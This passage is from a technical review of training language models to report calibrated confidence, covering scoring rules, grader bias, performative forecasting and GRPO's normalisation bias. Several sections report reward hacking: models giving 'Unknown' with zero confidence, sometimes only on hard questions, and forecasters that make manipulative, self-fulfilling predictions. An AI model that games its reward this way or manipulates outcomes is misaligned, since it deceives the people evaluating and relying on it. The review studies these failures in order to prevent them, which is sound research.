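where the sum runs over all the chains the model might write. Suppose 70% of chains conclude "yes", 30% conclude "no", and the model repeats the conclusion with a probability of 0.99. The answer probability is then 0.696, although the tokens of any one response suggest 0.99. Drawing many responses and counting the answers estimates 0.696. Such counts are not always calibrated either: with this method, Nakkiran and colleagues found their base models underconfident after step-by-step reasoning. And training on a correctness reward moves the share of chains that conclude "yes" towards 1, so counting answers then fails as well.

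Yaldiz and colleagues argue that rewarding whole responses cannot fix the final token's probability, because almost no sampled response gives that token a moderate probability that the reward could reinforce. They instead add a separate loss on the final token. If the answer was right, the loss pushes its probability towards 1. If it was wrong, the loss pushes the probabilities towards an equal split between the options. This reduces overconfidence, but the loss is not a proper scoring rule. With two options and an answer that has a 70% chance of being right, the average loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85, rather than 0.7.

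Using the correct label as the target would be proper, but the model would then have to answer "no" three times out of ten after reasoning that concludes "yes". Yaldiz and colleagues want to avoid such contradictions, so they never push the probability of the chosen answer below an equal split.

On common-sense questions, the smallest model tested had an ECE of 0.24 after training with a correctness reward and 0.16 when the extra loss was added. Training it to answer without reasoning, under the ordinary log loss, gave an ECE of 0.07, but accuracy was 69%, compared with 74% for both versions that reasoned. On some other datasets, the extra loss gave better calibration than training without reasoning, so it is not settled which method calibrates better.

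Computation that produces no text seems to harm calibration less. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) built a typed decision model that runs the same layers up to eight times before it answers, and trained the probabilities after every run with the log and Brier losses. Confidence kept rising after the answers had settled, but the ECE rose only from 0.08 after three runs to 0.09 after eight. This may be partly because the model has no written conclusion to copy.

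### Predictions again, or for the first time?

These training methods end in different places. For a 70% event, ideal training would give the following probabilities:

| What the training scores | Stated probability | Probability of writing that number | Answer probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | not scored | not scored | 1 |
| Correctness and the stated number | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
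| Distribution over numbers (ConfTuner) | 0.7 | 1 | not scored |
| Answer probability | none | none | 0.7 |

Pretraining had made the model's answer probability a prediction, but not its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues started from a pretrained Qwen model whose stated confidence on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.53 and an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. This is not surprising, because when people write "I'm 90% sure", the number is about their own knowledge. A model can therefore learn to predict such text well without learning how often its own answers are right.

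Scoring the stated number therefore makes that number predictive, but not the probability with which the model gives an answer. The combined reward of Damani and colleagues still pushes the answer probability towards 1. An answer with chance c of being right earns an average of c from the correctness term and, with a calibrated report, loses c(1 − c) through the Brier term, which leaves c². If "yes" has a 0.7 chance of being right and "no" has 0.3, they earn 0.49 and 0.09, so a model that says "yes" with probability p earns 0.09 + 0.4p on average. The slope is the same as under the correctness reward alone.

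After such a collapse, the token probabilities retain varying amounts of information about whether an answer is right. Damani and colleagues also computed the average probability of the answer tokens for the model they had trained on correctness alone. On HotpotQA the model was right 63% of the time and this measure had an ECE of 0.36, which implies an average probability of about 0.99. But its AUROC was 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.69 of the confidence stated by the model trained with the Brier score. The small differences just below 1 still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, and a statistical correction might have recovered usable probabilities from them. On mathematics the AUROC was 0.52, so there was almost nothing to recover.

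The new channel seems to draw mostly on information the model already has. Li and colleagues froze the Llama model and trained only a new output layer, which read the model's internal state at the end of its answer. This gave an average ECE of 0.13 and an average AUROC of 0.66 over the five datasets, close to the 0.11 and 0.67 from training the model itself. The state after the answer also matters, since the average ECE rose to 0.18 when the model had to state its confidence before answering.

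### The event that the number predicts

The scoring rule never sees whether an answer is true. It sees the verdict of a grader, which is whatever decides during training that an answer was correct or that an event occurred. The best report is therefore the chance that the grader will say "correct". If an answer is right with chance c, and the grader accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the best report is

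q = cs + (1 − c)f.

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, an answer with a 90% chance of being right should get a probability of 0.86. Random errors like these only pull the probabilities towards the middle, but systematic errors can distort them more.

Damani and colleagues, for example, count a HotpotQA answer as right only if it matches the reference answer exactly. Suppose a model graded this way answers 100 questions about names and 100 about dates, and gets 80 of each right. The grader accepts all 80 right names but only 40 of the right dates, because the other 40 are in a different format from the reference answers. The model then earns the highest reward by stating a probability of 0.8 for names and 0.4 for dates.

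A test with the same grader would show an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.71. Measured against the true answers, the ECE is 0.2 and the AUROC is 0.5, because the model is right equally often on both kinds of question and its probabilities depend only on which kind it was asked. Testing on new questions would not expose the grader's error, since the grader would repeat it, but having people check a sample of its verdicts would.

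Antunes and colleagues trained a version of their model to sort legal documents into 28 types, using labels from the language-model classifier that their company already ran. On held-out documents, the model agreed with that classifier 91% of the time, with an ECE of 0.011. As they point out, this measures agreement with the classifier, not accuracy as judged by people. When the model gives "appeal" a probability of 0.9, it predicts that the classifier would choose "appeal" nine times out of ten. If the classifier regularly labeled some other kind of filing as an appeal, a model well calibrated to its labels would repeat the mistake with high confidence.

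Developers can choose which event the model's probability predicts. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers on two of their datasets, so there the stated confidence predicts whether GPT-4o will judge an answer correct. They also trained the Llama model to state confidence in answers that GPT-4o had written, and its numbers were better calibrated than GPT-4o's own, with an average ECE of 0.10 against 0.16. For questions on which human annotators disagreed, Gan and colleagues used the share of annotators who chose each option as the target, so the model's probability for an option predicts the share of people who would choose it.

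The number's calibration also depends on which questions the model was trained on. Before training, Llama answered 36% of HotpotQA questions correctly and 80% of those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After Li and colleagues trained it on HotpotQA, the ECE was 0.04 on HotpotQA and 0.13 on GSM8K. When they trained it on GSM8K instead, the ECE was 0.08 on GSM8K and 0.23 on HotpotQA. The model may partly be learning how often it answers familiar kinds of questions correctly.

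Antunes and colleagues found the same dependence with answer probabilities. An earlier version of their model, trained with proper scoring rules on public datasets and invented organisations, gave its top choice an average probability of 0.87 on new invented cases, but that choice was right in only 68% of them. Adjusting the temperature on separate invented cases reduced the ECE from 0.19 to 0.03. The same adjustment made the probabilities worse on public datasets, and nearly doubled the log loss on one.

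## What if the model can influence the event it is scored on?

The proofs that a proper scoring rule rewards honest reports assume that the forecaster cannot influence the predicted event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that John McCarthy made this assumption explicit in 1956. A language model can violate the assumption in two ways. A model that rates its own answer also chooses that answer, so it affects how likely the answer is to be marked correct. And if people read the model's forecast of a public event, they may act on it and change the event's probability.

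### When the model chooses the answer it rates

Suppose the best answer a model can find has a 30% chance of being right. Under the Brier reward alone, giving that answer with a stated confidence of 0.3 earns −0.21 on average. The model could instead write something that is certainly wrong, such as "Unknown", and state a confidence of 0. That confidence is perfectly calibrated and earns 0, the highest possible Brier reward. A certainly right answer with a stated confidence of 1 would earn the same, but it is much harder to produce.

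Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the answer as fixed and training only the confidence. It doesn't arise for Turtel and colleagues either, because a model that forecasts tariffs does not choose whether the government lifts them. But a developer who wants to train the answer and the confidence together has to reward correctness as well, and the balance between the two rewards matters. The following table gives the average reward of a model that honestly states its chance of being right:

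| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness plus log score | Correctness minus twice the Brier score | Correctness minus the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A deliberately wrong answer gets a reward of 0 in every column if the model states a probability of 0, or slightly less under the log score if the stated probability has to be slightly above 0. The model therefore does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer wherever the table has a negative number. With correctness plus the log score, this happens when the chance of being right is below about 0.65, and with a double-weight Brier score when it is below 0.5. With correctness minus the ordinary Brier score, the average reward is the square of the chance of being right,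 so an answer that is more likely to be right always gets a higher average reward.

Damani and colleagues, who trained their models with this last reward, state the result as a two-part theorem. First, for any answer the model gives, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. Second, among answers with confidence calibrated this way, the average reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

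### How large the correctness reward has to be

Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. A calibrated model whose answer is right with chance c earns on average

E(c) = c·f(c) + (1 − c)·g(c).

The slope of this curve is

E′(c) = f(c) − g(c) + [c·f′(c) + (1 − c)·g′(c)].

The bracketed term is the effect of a small change in the report, which is zero at the honest report if the rule is proper. This leaves E′(c) = f(c) − g(c), so a slightly better answer raises the expected score exactly when a right answer scores higher than a wrong one at the current confidence.

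Under the Brier score alone, f(c) − g(c) is 2c − 1, which is negative whenever c is below 0.5. Adding a correctness reward of size λ raises the difference to λ + 2c − 1. Damani and colleagues used λ = 1, the smallest value that keeps the difference from going negative for any c. The correctness reward tilts Savage's bowl-shaped curve enough that its left side no longer slopes downwards.

For the log score, the difference is λ + ln(c/(1 − c)), and the logarithm falls without limit as c approaches 0, so no correctness reward is large enough to offset it. Damani and colleagues therefore limit their general result to bounded scoring rules, for which the correctness reward can exceed the most the score can favour a wrong answer over a right one. Restricting the stated confidence also makes the log score bounded. If the model may only state numbers from 0.001 to 0.999, the range Turtel and colleagues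 used, a correctness reward of about 6.9 is enough.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, extended this to rewards in which the bonus for being right may itself depend on the stated confidence. They ask for three properties:

- **Interpretability:** as the stated confidence rises, the reward for a right answer rises and the reward for a wrong answer falls.
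- **Proper scoring:** for any given answer, f and g together form a strictly proper scoring rule.
- **Best effort:** a calibrated model earns more when its answers are more likely to be right.

They call a reward with these properties "non-hackable". In a weaker version, the rewards may also stay level where the strict version has them rise or fall. They prove that a smooth pair f and g has the weaker properties exactly when

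f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q ≤ 0 for every q between 0 and 1,

and f is at least as large as g at the lowest confidence. The equality is the condition that the bracket above is zero. The inequality ensures that the honest report is a maximum and not a minimum. It also means that f − g can only grow as confidence rises, which is why checking the lowest confidence is enough. For correctness minus the Brier score, both ratios equal −2, and f and g are both 0 at zero confidence, so it passes with nothing to spare. If the ratios are always negative, as they are here, the strict properties hold too.

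### Rewards built from the option to abstain

Another way to discourage guessing is to let the model decline to answer. Tan and colleagues consider a quiz that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026. A right answer gains 1 point, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where the quiz-setter chooses the threshold t. On average, answering scores better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2·3 = 0.2 on average, while one with a 70% chance scores −0.2.

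A stated confidence can stand in for many such decisions at once. If a model states 0.6, one can count it as answering in every quiz with a threshold below 0.6 and abstaining in all the others. Adding up the results, with a weight w(t) for each threshold, gives

f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt and g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt.

Jiayun Wu and colleagues and, separately, Sean Wu and colleagues had proposed rewards of this type. Tan and colleagues prove that every such reward is non-hackable in the weaker sense, and that every non-hackable reward has this form, apart from constants added to f and g.

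With the weight w(t) = 2(1 − t), the integrals give f(q) = 1 − (1 − q)² and g(q) = −q², which is the reward of Damani and colleagues. They designed it as a correctness bonus plus a calibration penalty, but it also works as a set of quizzes in which the lenient ones count most. Equal weights give f(q) = q and g(q) = q + ln(1 − q), which Tan and colleagues call the Brier–log hybrid. The log score would need the weight 1/t, but the construction then fails because the integral of 1/t diverges at t = 0.

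The weights do not change which report is best, but they change how much an error lowers the expected reward. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.5 or 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers it by 0.04 under the Brier-based reward. Under the hybrid, stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05 and stating 0.9 by 0.13, so a model that can't be exact does better to err on the low side. Tan and colleagues constructed families of rewards that lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence in this way. In training, the models' errors mostly followed the predicted order, from the most overconfident under a plain correctness reward to the least overconfident under the hybrid. The exception was a Qwen3 model trained on mathematics, which often failed to give its answers in a valid format.

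### When models give up in practice

A reward that makes giving up profitable does not always lead a model to do so. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and two versions of HotpotQA. In the modified version, they removed two of the source texts at random, so that some questions became much harder. These are the percentages of right answers after training with various rewards:

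| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32 | 53 | 63 | 21 | 66 |
| Brier alone or log alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness plus log | 27 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 65 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 32 | 0 | 53 | 10 | 65 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 31 | 51 | 63 | 20 | 65 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 32 | 33 | 61 | 19 | 64 |

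On every dataset, the model stopped answering correctly when it was trained with a scoring rule alone. By the end of training, models that exploited their reward gave responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A model that always did this would have a perfect Brier score and an ECE of 0, so calibration results are informative only when reported with accuracy.

On the modified HotpotQA questions, the model gave up selectively. With the double-weight Brier score, it lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This roughly matches the theory, since giving up raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is below 0.5. Selective failure is harder to notice than a total collapse, and Tan and colleagues warn that a developer could miss it if overall accuracy still rose during training.

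The other results fit the theory less well. On hard BigMath problems, the model was right only about a third of the time, yet the double-weight Brier score barely lowered its accuracy. One possible reason is that an average of 32% can come from a mix of problems the model nearly always solves and problems it nearly never solves, and giving up on the second kind hardly changes accuracy. On DeepMath, the same reward led to a total collapse, which is more than the incentive explains. A model trained for correctness solved 53% of the easy problems, so its chance of solving some of them must have been above 0.5, and attempting those would have earned more than giving up. Perhaps the model gave up early in training, while its attempts were still poor. Once every sampled response says "Unknown", the model gets no evidence that an attempt would earn more. Tan and colleagues leave to future work the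 question of exactly when models exploit these rewards.

One version of the log reward caused no visible trouble. Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of the log score to about 0.19, so that a correct answer earns more reward than a wrong one at any stated confidence above 1/203, or about 0.5%. Accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained on correctness alone. So the unbounded penalty is a problem in practice only if the model can state confidences at which the penalty outweighs the correctness reward.

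### Giving up when the incentive is right

The hybrid satisfies all three properties, but it still lowered the model's accuracy on easy DeepMath problems by about 20 percentage points. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, found something similar when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions about the news, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. They compared a reward they call the "Brier score" with one that adds a correctness term. The model trained with the first reward answered "Unknown" with a confidence near 0 in about 40% of samples. With the correctness term, it did so in about 4% of samples, its accuracy was higher, and its Brier score was equally good.

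Their "Brier score" is misleadingly named. It gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, so the version with the added term rewards correctness twice. The 40% therefore arose under a reward that formally favours better answers, unlike the collapses in the experiments that used only the Brier score.

Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the tiny reward for unlikely guesses, which gives the model little reason to explore. A calibrated guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, barely more than "Unknown", which earns 0. In 19 cases out of 20, the guess is wrong and earns slightly less than "Unknown". The second correctness term raises the average to 0.0525, which is 21 times as much.

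Overconfidence may make this worse. The theorem compares answers that are already calibrated, but a model at the start of training is not. If an answer has a chance c of being right and the model states q, the combined reward averages

q(2c − q),

which is negative whenever the stated confidence is more than twice the real chance. A model that states 0.7 for answers that are right 30% of the time earns −0.07 per question, so it would do better to say "Unknown" until it has learned to lower its confidence. With the second correctness term, it earns 0.23. The hybrid is harsher on overconfidence: stating 0.9 for an answer with a 50% chance earns −0.25 under the hybrid and +0.09 under the combined reward. This could explain the hybrid's lower accuracy on DeepMath, although nobody has tested it.

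The extra correctness term does not depend on the stated number, so it leaves the incentive for calibration unchanged. A correctness reward of 1 is enough for the theorem, but a larger one seems safer in training, especially on hard questions.

### When the forecast changes the world

Suppose a model publishes forecasts of whether crowdfunding campaigns will reach their targets. Donors prefer campaigns that look likely to succeed, so when the model announces a probability q, the chance of success becomes 0.4 + 0.4q. If it announces 0.5, the chance becomes 0.6, so the forecast is too low. The only forecast that equals the chance it produces is 2/3.

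Researchers call such forecasts performative, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes them as common wherever a prediction concerns people. The usual formula for the expected Brier loss still holds, as the squared error of the forecast plus the variance of the outcome, c(1 − c). But the announcement now affects both terms:

| Announced probability | Resulting chance | Squared error | Outcome variance | Expected Brier loss |
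|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The model gets its best score by announcing that success is certain, even though one campaign in five then fails. The forecast is off by 0.2, but announcing it makes the outcome more predictable, which improves the score more than the error lowers it. The incentive to answer "Unknown" is similar, since in both cases the model scores better by making the event easier to predict.

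Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that this problem is general. For any strictly proper rule, there are situations in which exactly one forecast is self-consistent and another forecast scores better. Under mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it is 0 or 1. For the Brier score, they also bound the error. If a change in the forecast moves the chance by at most α times as much, then

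|q − c| ≤ α·|q − 0.5|

at the best-scoring forecast q. In the crowdfunding example, α is 0.4 and q is 1, so the bound is 0.2, exactly the error in the table. A forecaster with little influence thus has little to gain from misreporting, and the temptation is smallest near 50%.

Even self-consistent forecasts can be harmful. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the response curve they chose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The Brier loss is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so the score does not favour the calm outcome over the panic. On the same curve, forecasting a run with certainty makes the chance of one 94.6% and gives a loss of 0.054, the lowest of any forecast.

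### Can a better rule remove the incentive?

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, some proper scoring rule keeps the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the chance that results from announcing it. But such rules have to penalise the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with them might be accurate near 2/3 but not near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule achieves this closeness. In 948 simulated worlds with five outcomes each, the best-scoring forecast under the Brier score was an average distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities. Because the simulated worlds were random, this figure is weak evidence of how much influence real forecasts have. Chan (2022), *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models yes-or-no forecasts with audits and finds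 that strictly proper rules also fail to deter manipulation, but that a simple class of other rules deters it.

A forecaster can also predict what would happen under each possible reaction to the forecast. An unconditional forecast of a Covid-19 wave may have no correct value, because a high forecast would lead the authorities to prevent the wave and a low one would lead them to let it come. Boeken and colleagues point out that forecasting cases both with and without social distancing removes this difficulty, provided that the forecast affects cases only through the authorities' decision.

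Correct forecasts then exist, but the ordinary scoring rules do not always reward them. Suppose a company can fund one of two projects, A with a 50% chance of success and B with a 25% chance, and funds the one with the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead the company to fund A, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead states 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the company funds B, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. The forecast for B is accurate, and since A never goes ahead, nobody discovers that the forecast for A was false. Boeken and colleagues, who adapted this example from earlier work, prove that no ordinary scoring rule of any practical interest avoids such problems in all cases.

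They offer two remedies. If the forecaster's main reward is the company's own payoff, the forecaster gains by steering the company to project A. Adding a Brier term too small to outweigh the difference in payoff between the projects then makes the forecast for the funded project accurate. The combined reward of Damani and colleagues has the same structure, with correctness in place of the company's payoff and the answer in place of the project.

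The other remedy is to estimate how unpredictable the outcome was and subtract that from the loss, so that only the forecaster's error counts. This requires at least two outcomes of the same option under the same forecast. It might work for thousands of similar crowdfunding campaigns, but not for a single election.

### What training on resolved questions removes

The simplest protection is to train on events whose outcomes are already settled. Turtel and colleagues did this, as did Chandak and colleagues, who built their training questions from news published up to April 2025. The model can't change a past event by writing about it, so α is zero and an honest report again scores best.

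If the model names an answer, as in Chandak and colleagues' questions, its wording could still influence the grader. They used one language model to judge answers during training and a different one for the final tests, so that tricks that worked on the training judge would be less likely to inflate the results.

Once people read the forecasts, the forecasts affect outcomes again, even if the model has no incentive to influence them. Suppose campaigns succeeded half the time before anyone published forecasts. A model trained on those campaigns forecasts a 0.5 chance of success, and publishing that forecast raises the chance to 0.6. If the developer retrains the model on the new outcomes, its forecast rises to 0.6 and the chance becomes 0.64, then 0.656 after another round, and so on towards 0.667. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, such repeated retraining ends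 at a self-consistent forecast, because each round treats the outcomes as given and only fits the forecasts to them.

Reinforcement learning on live outcomes can train the model to make manipulative forecasts. If the model announces various probabilities, each to its own audience and with its own outcome, those near 1 get higher rewards and training reinforces them. Oesterheld and colleagues note that policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, would optimise for the manipulative forecast in this way. GRPO might weaken the effect if it scored all eight responses against one shared outcome, because a more predictable outcome would raise all eight rewards and subtracting the group's average would remove most of that gain.

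The incentive can also return without any training on live outcomes. A developer might train several models on resolved questions, publish their forecasts for a year and keep the model with the best score. This selection would favour a model whose forecasts happened to make events more predictable, even if no model had been rewarded for this in training.

We don't know how a model trained only on settled events would behave when it can influence an outcome. It may have learned to report the probability that the evidence supports, or to give whatever number will score best. Both produce the same forecasts on past events, so training rewards them equally. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model may pursue a different objective on new predictions even if it was trained with the right incentives. Their results on performative forecasts, like those of Chan and of Boeken and colleagues, come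 from proofs and simulations, not from experiments with language models.

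## Does the training algorithm preserve the incentive to report honestly?

A proper scoring rule determines the reward for each forecast, but the training algorithm may rescale the rewards before using them to update the model. Rescaling can favour an overconfident report over an honest one, even if the scoring rule is strictly proper and the model doesn't influence the event. The standard version of GRPO has this effect.

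### Dividing by the spread of the rewards

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives the usual argument that this division makes training less sensitive to the scale of the reward and the training signal less noisy. Turtel and colleagues left the division out, but *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), a paper on calibration, still presents GRPO with it.

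All the forecasts in a group face the same outcome, so the group has one standard deviation if the event happens and another if it does not. Suppose four responses give a 70% event probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the reward is minus the Brier score. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it does not. Averaging over the two outcomes by their chances gives these advantages:

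| Stated probability | Mean subtracted | Mean subtracted, then divided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.025 | +0.38 |
| 0.8 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.7 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.6 | +0.005 | −0.66 |

Without the division, training favours 0.7, the true chance. With it, training favours 0.9 and slightly discourages 0.7.

Under the Brier reward, stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 gains 0.08 if the event happens and loses 0.32 if it does not, which lowers the expected reward when the true probability is 70%. The division turns the gain into 1.41 and the loss into 1.90. The loss is now only about a third larger than the gain, instead of four times as large, so overstating the probability raises the expected reward.

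### How the error feeds on itself

Let c be the true chance, and let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the rewards when the event happens and when it does not. Bereket and Leskovec showed that, in large groups, the division multiplies the weight of each outcome by about 1/σ₁ or 1/σ₀. The weights are then c/σ₁ and (1 − c)/σ₀ instead of c and 1 − c, and the best report becomes

c* = (c/σ₁) / (c/σ₁ + (1 − c)/σ₀).

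For a 70% event with spreads of 0.1 and 0.3, the weights are 0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.3 = 1, so the best report is 7/8, or 0.875.

The spreads differ because a change in the report affects the reward more under the outcome with the lower reported probability. Near a report q, raising the stated probability by a small amount d changes the Brier reward by 2(1 − q)d if the event happens and by −2qd if it does not. When the reports cluster around q, σ₀/σ₁ is therefore about q/(1 − q). The log score has slopes of 1/q and −1/(1 − q), which give the same ratio. Every other smooth proper rule also gives this ratio, by the condition on f and g that Tan and colleagues derived.

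In terms of odds, which are the chance of an event divided by the chance against it, the formula becomes

target odds = true odds × odds of the current report.

The true odds of a 70% event are 2.33. If the reports cluster around 0.7, the target is 0.845. Once they reach 0.845, the target rises to 0.927, then 0.967, and so on toward 1. Real training moves in smaller steps, but for any event with a chance above 50%, the target stays above the current report. Even for a 51% event, the reports end at the top of the scale, as they did with the plain correctness reward.

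Dividing by the standard deviation does little harm at the start of training if the reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the two standard deviations are then equal. Bereket and Leskovec confirmed this by simulating the advantages for a 70% event. GRPO's advantages were nearly right when the reports were evenly spread. When the reports were concentrated around 0.7, the advantages were too high for overconfident forecasts, and the error grew when the reports were very high. They found the same pattern with the log and Brier scores and suspected that it holds for strictly proper rules in general, but did not prove it. The odds formula supports their suspicion, at least when the reports are close together.

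### What happened in training

Bereket and Leskovec first trained a minimal model on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own rate of "yes" answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The model answered with one of 99 tokens, standing for probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99, and received the log score as its reward. After training with standard GRPO, the model stated 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every other category. Such forecasts should have an ECE of 0.24 if the rates are spread evenly, and the measured value was 0.239.

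They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on results from a laboratory experiment that used the gene-editing technique CRISPR to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time. The model had to state the probability that reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. Half the training cases were positive, and the test used genes absent from the training data.

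The comparison included two other algorithms, neither of which divides by the group's standard deviation. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) subtracts a separately trained model's prediction of the reward.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial | AUROC, artificial | ECE, CRISPR | AUROC, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
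|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Accuracy, the share of cases in which the outcome that the model called more likely occurred, was 0.75 for all four algorithms on the artificial questions and almost equal on the CRISPR task. A developer who tracked only accuracy would therefore have missed the problem. The log score would have revealed it. In the CRISPR run with standard GRPO, the average reward on validation questions began to fall early in training, although training was supposed to raise it. Bereket and Leskovec still tested the model at the same late stage as the others, to see the effect of continued training. Stopping earlier would probably have given a smaller error than 0.292.

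The bias should be weaker when a model rates its own answers and those answers vary. A group then contains both right and wrong responses, and applying a single standard deviation to all of them largely preserves the balance between the two. If the model gives the same answer every time, the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, and the formula applies in full. This is inferred from the mathematics rather than measured.

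### More than two outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes, such as which of five candidates will win an election. They trained a model that searches for news and then gives a probability for each outcome. Let cₖ be the chance of outcome k given the evidence the model has found, and σₖ the standard deviation of the rewards if k occurs. They prove that, for very large groups, an update with the division pushes the forecast towards probabilities proportional to

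cₖ / (σₖ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target is correct only if all the standard deviations are equal.

With three candidates whose chances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and spreads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the target is about 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07. Ye and colleagues prove that the target is never less concentrated than the true chances if likelier outcomes have smaller spreads. Otherwise, dividing by the spreads can flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes. Reversing the three spreads gives 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42, which makes the least likely candidate the favourite. The result applies to a single update with the evidence held fixed. In the actual training, responses to the same question could retrieve different articles, so the formula is only an approximation.

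They also tested the division in training, using GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters. Each run produced 3,188 forecasts of events that the model had not seen in training. The Brier scores below add up the squared errors over all the options, so they run from 0 to 2:

| Reward in training | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

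The untrained model scored 0.731 on the same benchmark, and giving every option equal probability scored 0.771. Training with the division therefore made the forecasts worse than no training. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. In Murphy's decomposition, most of the harm was to reliability and little was to resolution. The models trained with the division were too confident, as in the yes-or-no case.

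Unreadable answers account for part of the gap under the Brier reward. The run with the division produced 121 unreadable answers and the run without it produced 3, and each received the worst possible score. Leaving them out shrinks the gap from 0.09 to about 0.04. Under the log reward there were 10 and 13 unreadable answers, so nearly the whole gap comes from the probabilities. Ye and colleagues also compared only the forecasts that were valid in both runs, and the differences were still significant. Their tests cover variation between questions, not between repeated training runs.

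### When subtracting the mean also does harm

Subtracting the group's mean reward is normally harmless. Because the mean includes the response's own reward, subtracting it multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G in a group of G responses, or 7/8 in a group of eight, without changing the update's direction. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026), which trains typed decision models on proper scores, recommends using the mean of the other rewards to avoid this shrinkage. It also recommends against dividing by a standard deviation, although the recipe it examines calculates the standard deviation over a whole batch of questions.

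*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the mean becomes a problem when a response's reward depends on the other responses. One such reward could make answer probabilities predictive. Suppose 70% of people in a country would answer "yes" to a survey question, and a developer wants the model to say "yes" in 70% of its responses. The reward for a response is twice the share of people who give that answer, minus the fraction of the other responses that give it. The group's average reward is highest when the model's answer probabilities match the survey.

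GRPO nevertheless misses this optimum, even without dividing by the standard deviation. A response that repeats a common answer lowers the rewards of other responses with the same answer. This lowers the group's mean reward and so raises the response's own advantage. According to the formula Gao and colleagues derive, a model trained with eight responses per question would end up saying "yes" 97% of the time, and a model trained with two would always say "yes".

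They tested the case of two responses with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. GRPO raised the squared error between the model's answers and the survey results from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected version, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group, lowered it to 0.08. Ordinary scoring-rule rewards avoid this problem because each reward depends only on the response's own number and the outcome.

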